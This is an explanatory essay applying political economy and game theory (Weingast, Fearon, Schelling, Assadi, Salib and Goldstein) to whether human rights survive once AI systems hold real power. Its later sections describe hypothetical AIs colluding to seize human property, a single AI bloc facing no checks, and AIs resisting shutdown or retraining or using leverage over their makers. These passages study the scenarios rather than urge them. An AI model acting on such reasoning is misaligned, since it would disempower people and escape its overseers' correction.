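# Whether formal human rights still protect people after AI systems hold the real power

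## What it means for human rights to become ceremonial

Legal rights are claims that a person can make on other people and on the state, such as to keep a house, to vote or to get a fair trial. Constitutions, statutes and land registers record them. They protect people because a court, a newspaper, a trade union or a crowd usually acts when an official or a neighbour ignores them. Economists, political theorists and AI researchers have begun to ask what would happen to these rights if artificial intelligence (AI) systems took over most of the economy, the public administration and the means of force while existing laws stayed in place. People would still own things and vote, but it is less clear that either would benefit them.

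Human rights could become ceremonial without machines suddenly seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could gradually remove this need. If this is right, rights could remain in law, perhaps for a long time, after people have lost the leverage to enforce them.

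### An example society

Suppose that in a country of ten million people, humans own the land and most of the shares in its companies. They elect a parliament every four years, and parliament can veto any law and any use of armed force. AI systems do almost all the work. They run the farms and power stations, draft the bills parliament votes on, decide tax and benefit claims, write the judgments that human judges sign, and operate the police and the army.

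Suppose a retired teacher lives on the dividend from her shares in an electricity company, and the AI system that manages the company stops paying it. She complains to the regulator, where another AI system handles the file. She sues and wins, but a third system has to collect the money. If it doesn't, she can vote for a party that promises to make it pay, and parliament can pass the bill, but AI systems would have to carry out the new law. She has legal rights at every stage, but she gets her money only if an AI system does what the law requires.

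People today also depend on others to enforce their rights, since hardly anyone collects their own debts. But the judges and bailiffs who do this have flats and pensions too, so they need the same rules to hold, and they answer to voters and taxpayers who can make trouble for them. The example society has lost most or all of this shared interest and accountability.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, discussed a similar picture with Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). There too, AIs do essentially all the work while humans live off land and companies they still own. Assadi thinks this arrangement could last, provided AIs own property too.

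### Ceremonial rights and effective power

A ceremonial right is a right or title that law or custom still recognises but that its holder can no longer enforce. Effective power is the ability to decide what happens, whoever holds the title. The teacher's shares are ceremonial even in years when the dividend arrives on time, because she could do nothing if it stopped. A ceremonial right can still have value, because other parties may honour it for decades for their own reasons. The dispute is over whether they would do so.

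The distinction between ceremonial and real power is old. The journalist Walter Bagehot drew it for Britain in the 1860s, in the chapter "The Cabinet" of *The English Constitution*. He divided every long-lived constitution into "dignified" parts, which win the reverence of the population, and "efficient" parts, by which the government in fact works and rules. Queen Victoria headed the dignified part and the Prime Minister the efficient one. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole draw a similar distinction inside firms between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions.

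Bagehot's account of the Queen shows how a right can become ceremonial through disuse yet look intact until its holder needs it. On paper, she had a hundred powers that "waver between reality and desuetude", but she had no usable veto. Bagehot wrote that she would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her (*The Monarchy*, Standard Ebooks text). When she tried to appoint peers for life, the House of Lords replied that the Crown had once had that power but had lost it through long disuse.

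Bagehot also thought the dignified parts of the constitution were useful because they win the loyalty that the efficient parts rely on. He thought the monarchy acted as a disguise, letting the real rulers change without most people noticing. Both claims rest on his own observation of English life, coloured by his open contempt for ordinary voters, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as findings. The parallel with the example society is limited because the Queen's powers passed to ministers who answered to other people, whereas there the entire electorate has become ceremonial.

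People can lose effective power without feeling that they have lost anything. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people's absolute wealth holds steady or even grows while their influence shrinks. In a hypothetical economy that grows from 100 units to 4,000, for example, human spending might rise from 70 units to 140. People would be twice as rich, but their share of all spending would fall from 70 per cent to 3.5 per cent. Companies that once depended on human customers would then have other customers to please.

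Kulveit and colleagues describe the political side in similar terms. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve. Politicians would still make the decisions in name, but they would turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Their cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom now produce more elaborate art, and circulate it more widely, than before, while remaining marginal within the states around them. Those peoples became marginal through conquest and dispossession, so the comparison fits the outcome better than the process that led to it. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this relative disempowerment with absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs amid a rich economy. The example society begins in the relative condition, and the rest of the argument concerns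 whether ceremonial rights could keep it from sliding into the absolute one.

### How expectations hold an arrangement up

A puzzle about meeting a stranger helps explain why anyone would respect a right that its holder cannot enforce. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City, with no agreed place and no way to communicate. Each had to guess where the other would go, knowing that the other was guessing too. In an informal sample in New Haven, Connecticut, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon when asked to guess the time as well.

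Grand Central works as a meeting place because each person expects the other to expect it, though a hundred other places would be just as good. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, and stressed that its prominence depends on the time, the place and who the people are. Grand Central's prominence has been slipping. In 2005, *Is Grand Central Station still a focal point?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked whether it still qualified, now that trains matter less and a frequent visitor to Manhattan could go twenty years without setting foot there.

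Schelling's other games are closer to the question of rights because the players want different things. In one, two players win money only if both name the same side of a coin. Heads pays A three dollars and B two, and tails pays the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though it favoured A. In another game, one player had a sheet marked with an X and the other had a blank sheet. Each could add or erase a mark, and both won only if exactly one X remained, with the larger prize going to its holder. Most players left their sheets unchanged. Schelling attributed this to the status quo being more obvious than any change to it.

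That is encouraging for people who hold old titles, since an existing land register is a very obvious status quo. But the players in these games could not win alone. A focal point may have little influence on a party that can take the land and prosper whether or not anyone agrees.

Focal points depend on what people know about one another. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which each student has heard privately that the instructor will be late. They all know, but it isn't common knowledge, because each may think she is the only one. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each can now count on the others knowing and act on that.

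In a 2025 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the psychologist Steven Pinker applied the idea to dictatorships. Even if every citizen hates the regime, they may all stay at home because each fears protesting alone. Mounk, who was only "medium confident" in his explanation, suggested that many dictators keep holding elections that fool no one because cancelling them would publicly show all the discontented at once that the pretence was over. If he is right, even an election that decides nothing can be awkward for a regime to abolish.

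Expectations alone do not make a ruler behave. Economists call an arrangement self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a study of England around the revolution of 1688, North and Weingast (1989) say that a constitution must be self-enforcing, so that the main parties still have a reason to keep the bargain after they have made it. In later work on the American Supreme Court, Weingast frames the test as whether those with the power to disrupt democracy choose not to.

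North and Weingast illustrate the risk of lending to a king, who could simply keep the money. Kings are restrained by the need to borrow again, and medieval rulers mostly did repay. But Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and he could borrow from them instead. The Jewish lenders' legal claims were no weaker than they had been the year before, but he no longer needed their loans.

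### The four costs of breach

The accounting that follows is this reference's own device and comes from none of the works cited. Let G be what a stronger party would gain by breaking a right. Four costs of breach stand against it:

- R, retaliation by the holders of the right, through strikes, sabotage, revolt or a refusal to deal again;
- P, reaction by other powerful parties, who may fear for their own position;
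- L, loss of legitimacy, which is the belief, among subjects or among a ruler's own agents, that the ruler is entitled to obedience;
- U, the stronger party's own unwillingness, because its values or its training count against the act.

The stronger party keeps to the right while

G < R + P + L + U.

If violating a right brings a gain of 10 and costs of 6, 3, 2 and 1, the costs total 12 and the right stands. Without the cost of 6, which Edward I could remove when the Italians arrived, the costs total 6 and the right falls unless the remaining costs rise by more than 4 in total. If other powerful parties became more alarmed and P rose from 3 to 8, the costs would total 11 and the right would stand again, although its holders had done nothing to save it.

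Assadi's favourite example is the property in Alaska, which he values at something like a trillion dollars. He asks why the other 49 states do not vote to take it and share it out. He argues that the law would not stop them, since 49 states are enough to amend the Constitution, and that the Alaskans could not win a war. The restraint comes from everybody else, who would see that their own state might be next and would have less reason to work or invest. In the terms used here, the restraint comes mostly from P and a little from R. Filan objected that Alaskans resemble other Americans, while people who produce nothing may not resemble AIs closely enough for the AIs to worry that they would be next.

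The inequality helps keep track of the factors involved but does not measure them. Each cost is the one the stronger party expects, so a threat it does not believe adds nothing. One cost can also increase another, since a ruler who loses legitimacy at home may look weak to rivals abroad. G changes too, and a right that is safe in peacetime may fail in a war. North and Weingast point out that a king fighting for survival discounts the future heavily, which makes money in hand worth more to him and lost loans worth less.

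### Three cases of power shift

How many of the four costs remain depends on how much power has moved and who now holds it. In case 1, humans can still do serious harm. They may hold jobs that AI systems cannot yet do, or be able to destroy things the AIs value. Assadi notes that insurgents have often hurt much stronger enemies, and Filan notes that the more valuable the AIs' possessions are, the more there is to destroy, unless the AIs are also far better at guarding them. All four costs apply here, and using the figures above they total 12, which exceeds the gain of 10.

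In case 2, humans can no longer do such damage, but many AIs, or mixed groups of humans and AIs, share power and watch one another. R drops to zero and the other three total 6, so the right depends on whether one of the remaining powers would treat a wrong done to humans as a threat to itself.

In case 3, one AI or one united bloc holds all the power. It might be a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at almost every task, or a lasting alliance of less capable systems. P also drops out, leaving at most 3 to weigh against the gain of 10. The 2 for legitimacy counts only if the bloc still relies on agents or subjects who care whether it is entitled to rule.

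A society could move from one case to the next without any event marking the change. The teacher would keep receiving her dividend, and might not learn which case she was in until the payments stopped.

Writers disagree about whether human rights would last once AI systems hold the real power. Some expect written rights to hold because everyone can see when a written rule is broken, which lets people resist together and keeps retaliation a threat to whoever breaks it. Others, including Assadi, expect powerful AIs to uphold human rights because the AIs' own property and safety depend on the same rules. A third group thinks rulers of any kind need the inherited legal forms because their authority comes from those forms. A fourth group thinks these forms last only while something enforces them, and that whoever holds effective power will drop them once breaking them has few consequences.

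## The view that written rights let people resist together

Barry Weingast, the political scientist who studied the revolution of 1688 with North, gave this view its best-known form in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). He asked why officials respect the rights of citizens who are individually far weaker than they are. He answered that citizens enforce these rights themselves, and that their main difficulty is coordination. A ruler can usually survive the anger of one group, so each group is safe only if others will come to its aid. The others may doubt that the ruler has done wrong, or that anyone else will resist. The ruler can also wrong one group while paying another to stay out of it.

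A constitution helps people resist together by setting limits on a ruler in advance. Once the limits are common knowledge, anyone who sees the ruler break one can tell that it is time to act and that others can tell too. A ruler who expects this will stay within the limits. The constitution is a focal point, like Grand Central Station in Schelling's example of strangers trying to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Unlike those strangers, people who gather to resist a ruler may get hurt.

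### The game played once

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), by the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui, puts the argument in numerical form. It describes a game between a ruler and two citizens, called Anna and Beth here. The ruler moves first and can leave both women alone, take from one or take from both. Anna and Beth then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resisting lowers a woman's payoff by 1 whether or not it works, and it works only if both resist.

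The victim of a successful breach loses 6. Half of that is wasted in the taking, so the ruler collects 3. If he takes from Anna alone, he gives Beth 1 in return for her silence and keeps 2.

| What happens | Ruler | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach, no resistance | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler takes from Anna, nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Ruler takes from Anna, only Anna resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
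| Ruler takes from Anna, only Beth resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Ruler takes from both, nobody resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Any breach, both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose they play only once and the ruler takes from Anna. Beth gets 9 if she stays quiet, whatever Anna does, and 8 or 7 if she resists, so she stays quiet. Anna can predict this, and since resisting alone would lower her payoff from 2 to 1, she stays quiet too. The ruler can predict both choices. He gets 8 by robbing Anna and 6 by leaving her alone, so he robs her.

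An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Leaving aside equilibria in which players choose at random, the game has three when it is played once. The ruler robs Anna, Beth or both, and nobody resists. Leaving both women alone is not an equilibrium, although it gives the three players the highest total payoff, 22 compared with 19 when the ruler robs one woman and 16 when he robs both. Robbing both is his riskiest choice, because Anna and Beth would then each prefer resisting together to giving in together. He succeeds only if each expects the other to give in.

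Beth could promise to help, but when the time came she would still prefer a payoff of 9 to one of 7. A written constitution would not help either. Both women already know that the ruler has robbed Anna, and a constitution would not give Beth a reason to care.

### The game played repeatedly

Repetition can give Anna and Beth a reason to resist every breach, whoever the victim is. Weingast's solution uses trigger strategies, plans in which a single act changes a player's behaviour for good. Each woman resists every breach as long as the other has always done the same. If one ever lets a breach pass, the other stops resisting permanently. The ruler leaves both alone until one of them lets a breach pass, and from then on he robs both in every round.

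Now suppose the ruler robs Anna and offers Beth her share. If Beth accepts, she gets 9 now and 2 in every later round. If she resists, she gets 7 now and 8 in every later round. Accepting therefore gains her 2 today and loses her 6 in each round to come. How much those later losses weigh depends on her discount factor, written δ, which is the value to her today of receiving 1 in the next round. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the game might end. The later losses are worth 6δ/(1 − δ) to her today, so she resists if

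6δ/(1 − δ) > 2, which means δ > 1/4.

Cason and Mui give the same threshold. It is low, since anyone who values next year's income at more than a quarter of this year's meets it. Beth resists because a ruler who has got away with robbing Anna will rob Beth next, and Anna will not help. Beth doesn't have to like Anna or believe in justice. Assadi uses similar reasoning to explain why the other 49 states leave Alaska alone.

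The game also shows how much the ruler's loss from retaliation, R in the earlier inequality, depends on his beliefs. His gain G from robbing Anna is 2. If he expects both women to resist, R is 8, because he would go from 8 to nothing. If he expects either to stay quiet, R is zero. He can be deterred without being certain that both will resist. In a single round, if he thinks they will both resist with probability p, his expected payoff from a breach is 8(1 − p), which is less than the 6 he already has when p is above a quarter.

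Repeating the game makes good behaviour possible but not certain. The ruler robbing Anna in every round while nobody resists is also an equilibrium, so the players need some way to settle on the better one. In Weingast's account, a constitution does this by changing what Anna, Beth and the ruler expect of one another, while the payoffs in the table stay the same.

Cason and Mui add that the ruler can also respond to what happened in earlier rounds, which Weingast left out. If Beth resists on Anna's behalf, he can make Beth the next victim and offer the bribe to Anna. Beth then depends on Anna returning the favour, and if she is unsure that Anna would, she may keep quiet even though she hates what the ruler is doing. Rulers in Cason and Mui's laboratory sessions often used this tactic, and repetition alone did not come close to stopping divide and conquer.

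### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

People often disagree in good faith about whether someone has broken a rule, whereas Anna and Beth never argue about whether a robbery has taken place. Suppose the electricity company in the example society withholds its dividend for a year to rebuild a dam. The retired teacher may call this theft while another shareholder calls it prudence. Neither will go to much trouble for the other unless they see the act the same way.

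*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) builds a theory of law around the difficulty of acting together. In its model, one seller can trade with two buyers in each round and can cheat either of them. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating. One buyer refusing to trade for a round doesn't hurt the seller enough to deter him, but both refusing does. To coordinate, the buyers need a shared source that classifies conduct as lawful or unlawful, and each must know that the other consults it. A buyer will boycott on the other's behalf if the shared rules match her own judgement often enough that she prefers living with them to dealing with an undeterred seller.

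Hadfield and Weingast derive from this a list of features the rules need, which legal philosophers had reached by other arguments. The rules have to be public, clear, stable and general enough for a buyer to predict how they would apply to a new case. The buyer also has to be confident that the other buyer and the seller predict the same thing, which leaves little room for vagueness. When the rules are ambiguous, someone must have the authority to settle what they mean, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland.

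The model has no police force, and Hadfield and Weingast think law can exist without one. They cite ancient Athens, medieval Iceland, European merchant communities and California in the gold rush, before it had a state government. They also suggest that the rule of law needs the support of ordinary people, so it is unlikely to work where its only enforcer is a state agency with a monopoly on force. That would be a serious problem for the example society, where AI systems collect the debts and run the police.

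In their model, law also works only if the rules serve the people whose participation makes enforcement effective, and only those people. The seller can't ignore either buyer, because it takes both their boycotts to deter him. A third customer who bought almost nothing would not have this protection.

### Elections as a public signal

The ruler robs Anna in plain sight, but in a large country many wrongs are private. The teacher knows her dividend has stopped but may not know whether anyone else's has. The political scientist James Fearon studied this situation in the working paper *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006). He imagines a ruler who gives citizens shares of a fixed national income v in every period and keeps the rest. Protesting costs a citizen c, and the ruler falls if at least k citizens protest.

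If everyone can see the whole division, the citizens can restrain the ruler much as Anna and Beth do, by all protesting when he gives any one of them less than the agreed share. They still have to leave him something. A ruler who takes everything gets the whole income v once and then loses office, while one who keeps to the bargain gets v − X in every period, where X is the citizens' total. That stream is worth (v − X)/(1 − δ) today, so he keeps to the bargain only if X is at most δv. With an income of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, the citizens can have up to 90 and the ruler must get at least 10.

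The arrangement fails if citizens see only their own share and small protests go unnoticed. The ruler can safely cut off the teacher, since nobody else will see her protest, and he can do the same to everyone else. Fearon proves that in any peaceful equilibrium under these conditions the citizens get nothing, even though together they could remove the ruler at any time.

Elections on fixed dates help people coordinate a revolt in two ways. Everybody can see whether an election took place, so cancelling one is a public breach even if every other wrong is private. The vote count also combines many people's private experiences into one public number. In Fearon's model, people revolt if the ruler fails to hold the election, or if he loses and refuses to leave, and otherwise they do not. Fearon thought earlier writers had missed a puzzle. If rulers hold elections only because they fear revolt,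 why couldn't people skip the elections and use the threat of revolt directly? His answer is that without elections they would not know when to revolt.

In the published version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2011) examines two threats to this solution. A faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing an election, and subtle fraud may leave people unsure whether anyone broke the rules. Both would be worrying in a society where AI systems run the army and count the votes. Fearon finds that organisations that can measure and announce popular discontent can give a ruler a reason to keep elections fair. In the example society, these organisations would need to be independent of the AI systems they were checking.

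Even a rigged election that no longer decides anything may be worth keeping, because it can help people resist. *Autocratic Elections* argues that elections under dictators are focal points that let scattered opponents organise around a single event, which raises the risk of coups and popular revolutions.

### Rights as tripwires

Schelling had worked on a related problem between states, how to make a promise to fight for another country believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, he observed that some threats are persuasive without any effort. Nobody thought Churchill had needed to calculate whether to fight on the British beaches. Other governments could more easily doubt that Britain would go to war with Germany over Poland.

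The American promise to defend West Berlin was also open to doubt, because the city lay deep inside Soviet-controlled territory and the Allies kept only a small garrison there. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do against the Red Army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it impossible for the United States to let the matter drop, because its honour and reputation would be at stake. He also thought West Berlin's small size helped, because even a minor encroachment could not be overlooked.

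The garrison was a tripwire. It could not have defended the city, but an attack on it would have been obvious to everyone and would have set off a larger response. A legal right could work in the same way. The teacher cannot defend her dividend by herself. But suppose the law requires every company to pay on 1 March, and enough people and organisations have committed to act on any missed payment. Whoever stops her dividend then faces all of them, however little she is owed.

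This is a reason to prefer precise rights. A right to "a fair share" of the economy is a poor signal for resistance, because the share could shrink by one per cent a year without any one year giving people an obvious reason to act. People can more easily unite to defend a fixed payment on a fixed date, or a flat ban on holding anyone without trial.

The Berlin garrison mattered because the United States had a large army and nuclear weapons elsewhere, so the comparison is weaker if nobody is ready to respond when the line is crossed. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) also disputes the military case, arguing that small deployments do not deter aggression.

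### Why keep a right that nobody uses

In Weingast's equilibrium the ruler never breaches the constitution and the citizens never resist. The ruler complies because the citizens would resist a breach, so people who hold this view don't take disuse as evidence that a right is worthless. A presidential term limit, for example, may go unnoticed for decades until a president tries to stay on. The same was true of South Korea's limit on martial law until the president tested it in December 2024.

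The Queen's lost power to appoint peers for life looks like a counterexample. Weingast's model suggests that an unused right still works if people expect one another to react to a breach, and stops working when they no longer expect this, even if it is still in the statute book. But the two situations look alike until somebody tests the right.

An established limit on rulers is also hard to replace. Weingast describes policing rights as a coordination problem with asymmetries that citizens struggle to resolve without some central help. Each group would set the limit where it suits itself, and a ruler can exploit the disagreement. An old limit that everybody knows may be worth keeping even if few people would choose it today, especially if they would otherwise have to agree on a new one after a breach.

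### What the view predicts in each case

Weingast, Fearon and Hadfield developed these models to explain human societies. An AI system that commands the army could take the ruler's place in the models, provided it has something to lose and can form expectations about what people will do.

In case 1, where humans can still do serious harm, the view predicts that clear rights will mostly hold. A ruling AI that wanted more would wrong unpopular groups first, compensate the bystanders and avoid any single act that everybody would recognise as a breach. It could also make resistance harder. In Fearon's model, a citizen joins a revolt only if her share per period is at least c(1 − δ)/δ, where c is the cost of protesting and δ is the discount factor. When δ is 0.9, that threshold is a ninth of c. If surveillance made c ten times as large, a right would have to be worth ten times as much before anyone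 fought for it.

Humans as a group could also keep their leverage while most individuals lost theirs. Fearon's model has equilibria in which the ruler pays only a coalition large enough to topple him and gives everyone else nothing. The fewer people needed to topple him, the more each member can get. If only a few thousand grid engineers could still shut the machines down, the AI would have good reason to keep the engineers happy and, in this model, no reason to keep paying teachers.

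Case 2 begins when humans can no longer do such damage but many AIs, or mixed groups, share power. If Anna and Beth can no longer harm the ruler by resisting together, their constitution no longer gives him a reason to hold back, however well everybody understands it. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, reach a similar result for dictators considering fair elections. They argue that constitutional veto points are not enough to protect the old elite. In their account, top-down transitions are cases of power-sharing in which the old elite keeps control in practice. The humans in the example society are like an old elite that has given up control and has only its vetoes left.

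The model still applies to the AIs themselves. They may want a common set of rules to help them act together against any AI that tries to take too much, and old human law is an obvious candidate. But Hadfield and Weingast's limit applies here too, since the rules need only protect the AIs needed to enforce them. The rules would also protect humans if the AIs treated a breach against people as a sign that their own security was at risk, but nothing in Weingast's game makes them do so.

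In case 3, one AI or one united bloc holds all the power, so nobody else can resist effectively, even together. A written right could still help everyone recognize a breach, but no one could penalize the violator. On this view, written rights would not protect people by helping them resist in this case.

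## The view that AIs would protect human rights to protect their own

In Weingast's game, Beth resists on Anna's behalf because a ruler who gets away with robbing Anna will rob Beth next. She can also hope that Anna will defend her in return. Several writers on AI think the fear of being next might be enough by itself, so that powerful AIs would defend human property even if humans could do nothing for them in return.

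### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009, comparing life among robots, his term for AIs of every kind, to life in a foreign country. Someone who had to move abroad, he argued, would want a country where she could prosper without fear of robbery. She would not look for one whose people were short and sickly, or choose one by reading surveys of their values. Hanson thought his students and the experts at a workshop had both missed this point. His students wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and lower in status than people, while the experts mostly agreed that robots must have the right values.

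Hanson argued that while robots are roughly as capable as people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. He compared the choice people face once robots are far more capable to picking a country to retire in. A pensioner has few skills to sell, so she cares about low prices and neighbours who leave her savings alone. Hanson's condition was that robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, since robbing humans would then mean tampering with rules the robots themselves rely on. He expected humans' "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable but not central place in such a world.

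In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AIs with the wrong values would be a disaster. Hanson argued that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who share few values, as long as they know what behaviour to expect from one another and can translate each other's languages. He advised that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, with as few formal differences between them as possible.

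Hanson took more seriously the fear that richer robots would outbid people for scarce things such as sea views. When cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to pay for their upkeep. But horses owned nothing, and he thought modest savings and secure property rights could support many human descendants. The savings help only if the rights are secure, and the retired teacher in the example society cannot secure hers.

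### Turning a majority against the law

Hanson gave little detail about why robots would keep obeying the law. The AI researcher Katja Grace, who at first found his claim unlikely, worked out an explanation. She first reasoned that a stronger creature gains by taking someone's property if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the owner would produce with it. Cheap and efficient AIs might reach that point soon after overtaking humans. But Grace noticed that this reasoning covers one AI dealing with one person, while law involves many parties.

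Where there is no law and nobody is stronger than everyone else combined, the strongest coalition can rob the rest until a new coalition forms. In Grace's account, law ends this because a very large group commits in advance to side with whoever is attacked. The weak are safe as long as most of the power in the society backs the law, even if they hold none of it.

Grace gave two reasons why it would be hard to turn such a majority against a minority, and neither depends on human psychology. First, anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit the holders of more than half of the society's power without word reaching those who would punish the plot. Everyone approached can report it, and risks punishment for keeping quiet. Second, a successful robbery would make the next one easier to organise. Suppose ten AIs have equal power and humans have none. Six of the AIs could agree to rob the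 humans and then the other four AIs, and later four of the six could rob the remaining two. An AI invited to join the first robbery therefore has to consider whether it would be robbed in a later one.

Compassion and conformity also hold human societies together, and AIs may have less of either. To see how well law protects people without compassion, Grace suggested looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that the law still protects them somewhat, but she said she had not looked into it extensively. She also thought the protection would weaken if a few agents held most of the power, or if a sharp line divided humans from AIs.

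### Why owners who produce nothing might be safe

Assadi makes the fullest case for this view in *The case for AI property rights*. He starts with what property does for anyone who lives among others. If nobody owned houses, people would have to go from door to door each evening looking for an empty one. A restaurant owner who might lose the business tomorrow has little reason to clean the floors. He argues that secure property is a focal point and does not depend on affection, shared values, trade or a balance of force.

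He also doubts that respect for property comes from human instinct, which matters because AIs may not share human instincts. Hunter-gatherers typically expected a skilled hunter to hand over his kill. A hunter who refused faced ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. If people respect property today because doing so helps large societies function, AIs living in a large society would have the same reason to respect it.

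Assadi's main evidence that abandoning property does harm is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and abolished private trade. Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two-thirds. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their population. Lenin had predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within half a year, but within a few years he gave up trying to abolish property.

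Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the policy cannot explain the whole collapse. A more serious problem is that the peasants and factory owners were helping to produce what Russia consumed. In the example society, AIs run the farms and power stations, which would keep working if humans lost their shares. Output would fall only if the robbery made AIs worry about their own property and work or invest less.

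Assadi thinks AIs would protect humans' property rights because every AI may one day be obsolete. He imagines three kinds of AI, with A the least capable and C the most. The A AIs see the others rob the humans and realise that they are the next weakest. Filan objected that the robbery has an obvious stopping point, since the A AIs still do useful work and the humans do none. Assadi replied that better AIs will eventually replace the A AIs too, leaving them to live on their savings as the humans did. Robbing the humans would have set a precedent that owners who no longer work can lose everything.

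He uses the same reasoning to explain why the other 49 states leave Alaska alone, though in that case he grants that Americans' concern for Alaskans also plays a part.

A rough calculation shows how much fear of losing its own property would deter an AI from helping to seize humans' property. Suppose the AI owns 100 units of wealth and would gain 2 by taking part. Taking part is a mistake if it raises the chance that others will later take everything the AI has by more than 2 percentage points. But the AI may not become obsolete for a long time. If it values wealth that far off a tenth as much as wealth now, taking part is a mistake only if the chance rises by more than 20 points. Humans are therefore safer when they own little and AIs give more weight to the distant future.

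### AIs that never expect to be next

Filan asked what would happen if AI progress stopped, since the best AIs would then have no successors to fear. Assadi thought the most useful kind of AI might still change with fashions and new ways of organising companies, even after engineering had reached its limits. He also suggested that AIs might want to retire and live on their savings. Filan doubted that a company would choose to build a worker that wanted to retire, and Assadi said he did not want to rest the argument on that possibility.

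A harder case is one in which the most capable AIs do 60 per cent of all work and are sure to stay ahead, while weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi said the leading group might still leave humans alone, because robbing them could lead the weaker AIs to strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the leaders could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the freed computers, which the conquerors of Alaska would not be able to do. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own hardware, and that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for repetitive work, so the leaders would end up having to replace any they killed. They agreed that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to protect the computers.

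Filan also raised the human treatment of pigs. If the fear of being next were a strong motive, people who expect powerful AIs might stop killing animals to set a better example. Assadi replied that animals do not respect one another's lives either, so killing them breaks no shared rule. He added that most people have never thought about their own successors, whereas AIs will be unable to avoid the subject. But many people who work on AI risk have thought about it for years, and Filan noted that most of them are not vegetarian. That is some evidence that foresight alone does not produce such restraint.

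### Giving AIs something to lose

Assadi proposes giving property rights, including the right to earn wages, to future AIs whose goals persist from one task to the next. An AI with savings and trading partners would have to weigh the risk of losing them if it revolted and property rights collapsed, a risk that an AI with no property does not face. He thinks this would hold even for a paperclip maximiser, a standard example in AI safety of a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. These incentives would not restrain an AI that had harming people as a goal in itself.

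Denying rights to AIs could also give them a common cause against humans. Assadi cites slave revolts that led to indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti, where the first emperor, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered all the French in the country killed in 1804.

Assadi expects wages to encourage alignment, the effort to give AIs the goals their makers intend, because a company could recover the cost of building an AI only if the AI were willing to hand over some of its pay. Filan objected that if a company can train an AI to give away its wages, it can presumably train the AI to leave humans alone, so property rights add little. Assadi replied that the first AIs may be easy to align but that later generations could drift away from the intended goals. In terms of the four costs, an AI's own unwillingness (U) would protect people at first, and the AIs' fear for their own property (P) would have to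 take over as U weakened.

### The argument from trade

A related proposal depends on humans still having something to offer AIs. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that threats can control AIs only if humans have a lasting advantage over them, and recommends a social contract that benefits both sides. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain in detail how such benefits might prevent conflict. They begin by modeling relations between humans and AIs under present law as a game.

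| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. The company that owns an AI has good reason to do this if the AI's goals differ even moderately from the company's, and the law will back the company. The AI can foresee this. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

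A treaty not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no courts left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. If either side broke a contract of that size, a court could still enforce it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading can continue as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack.

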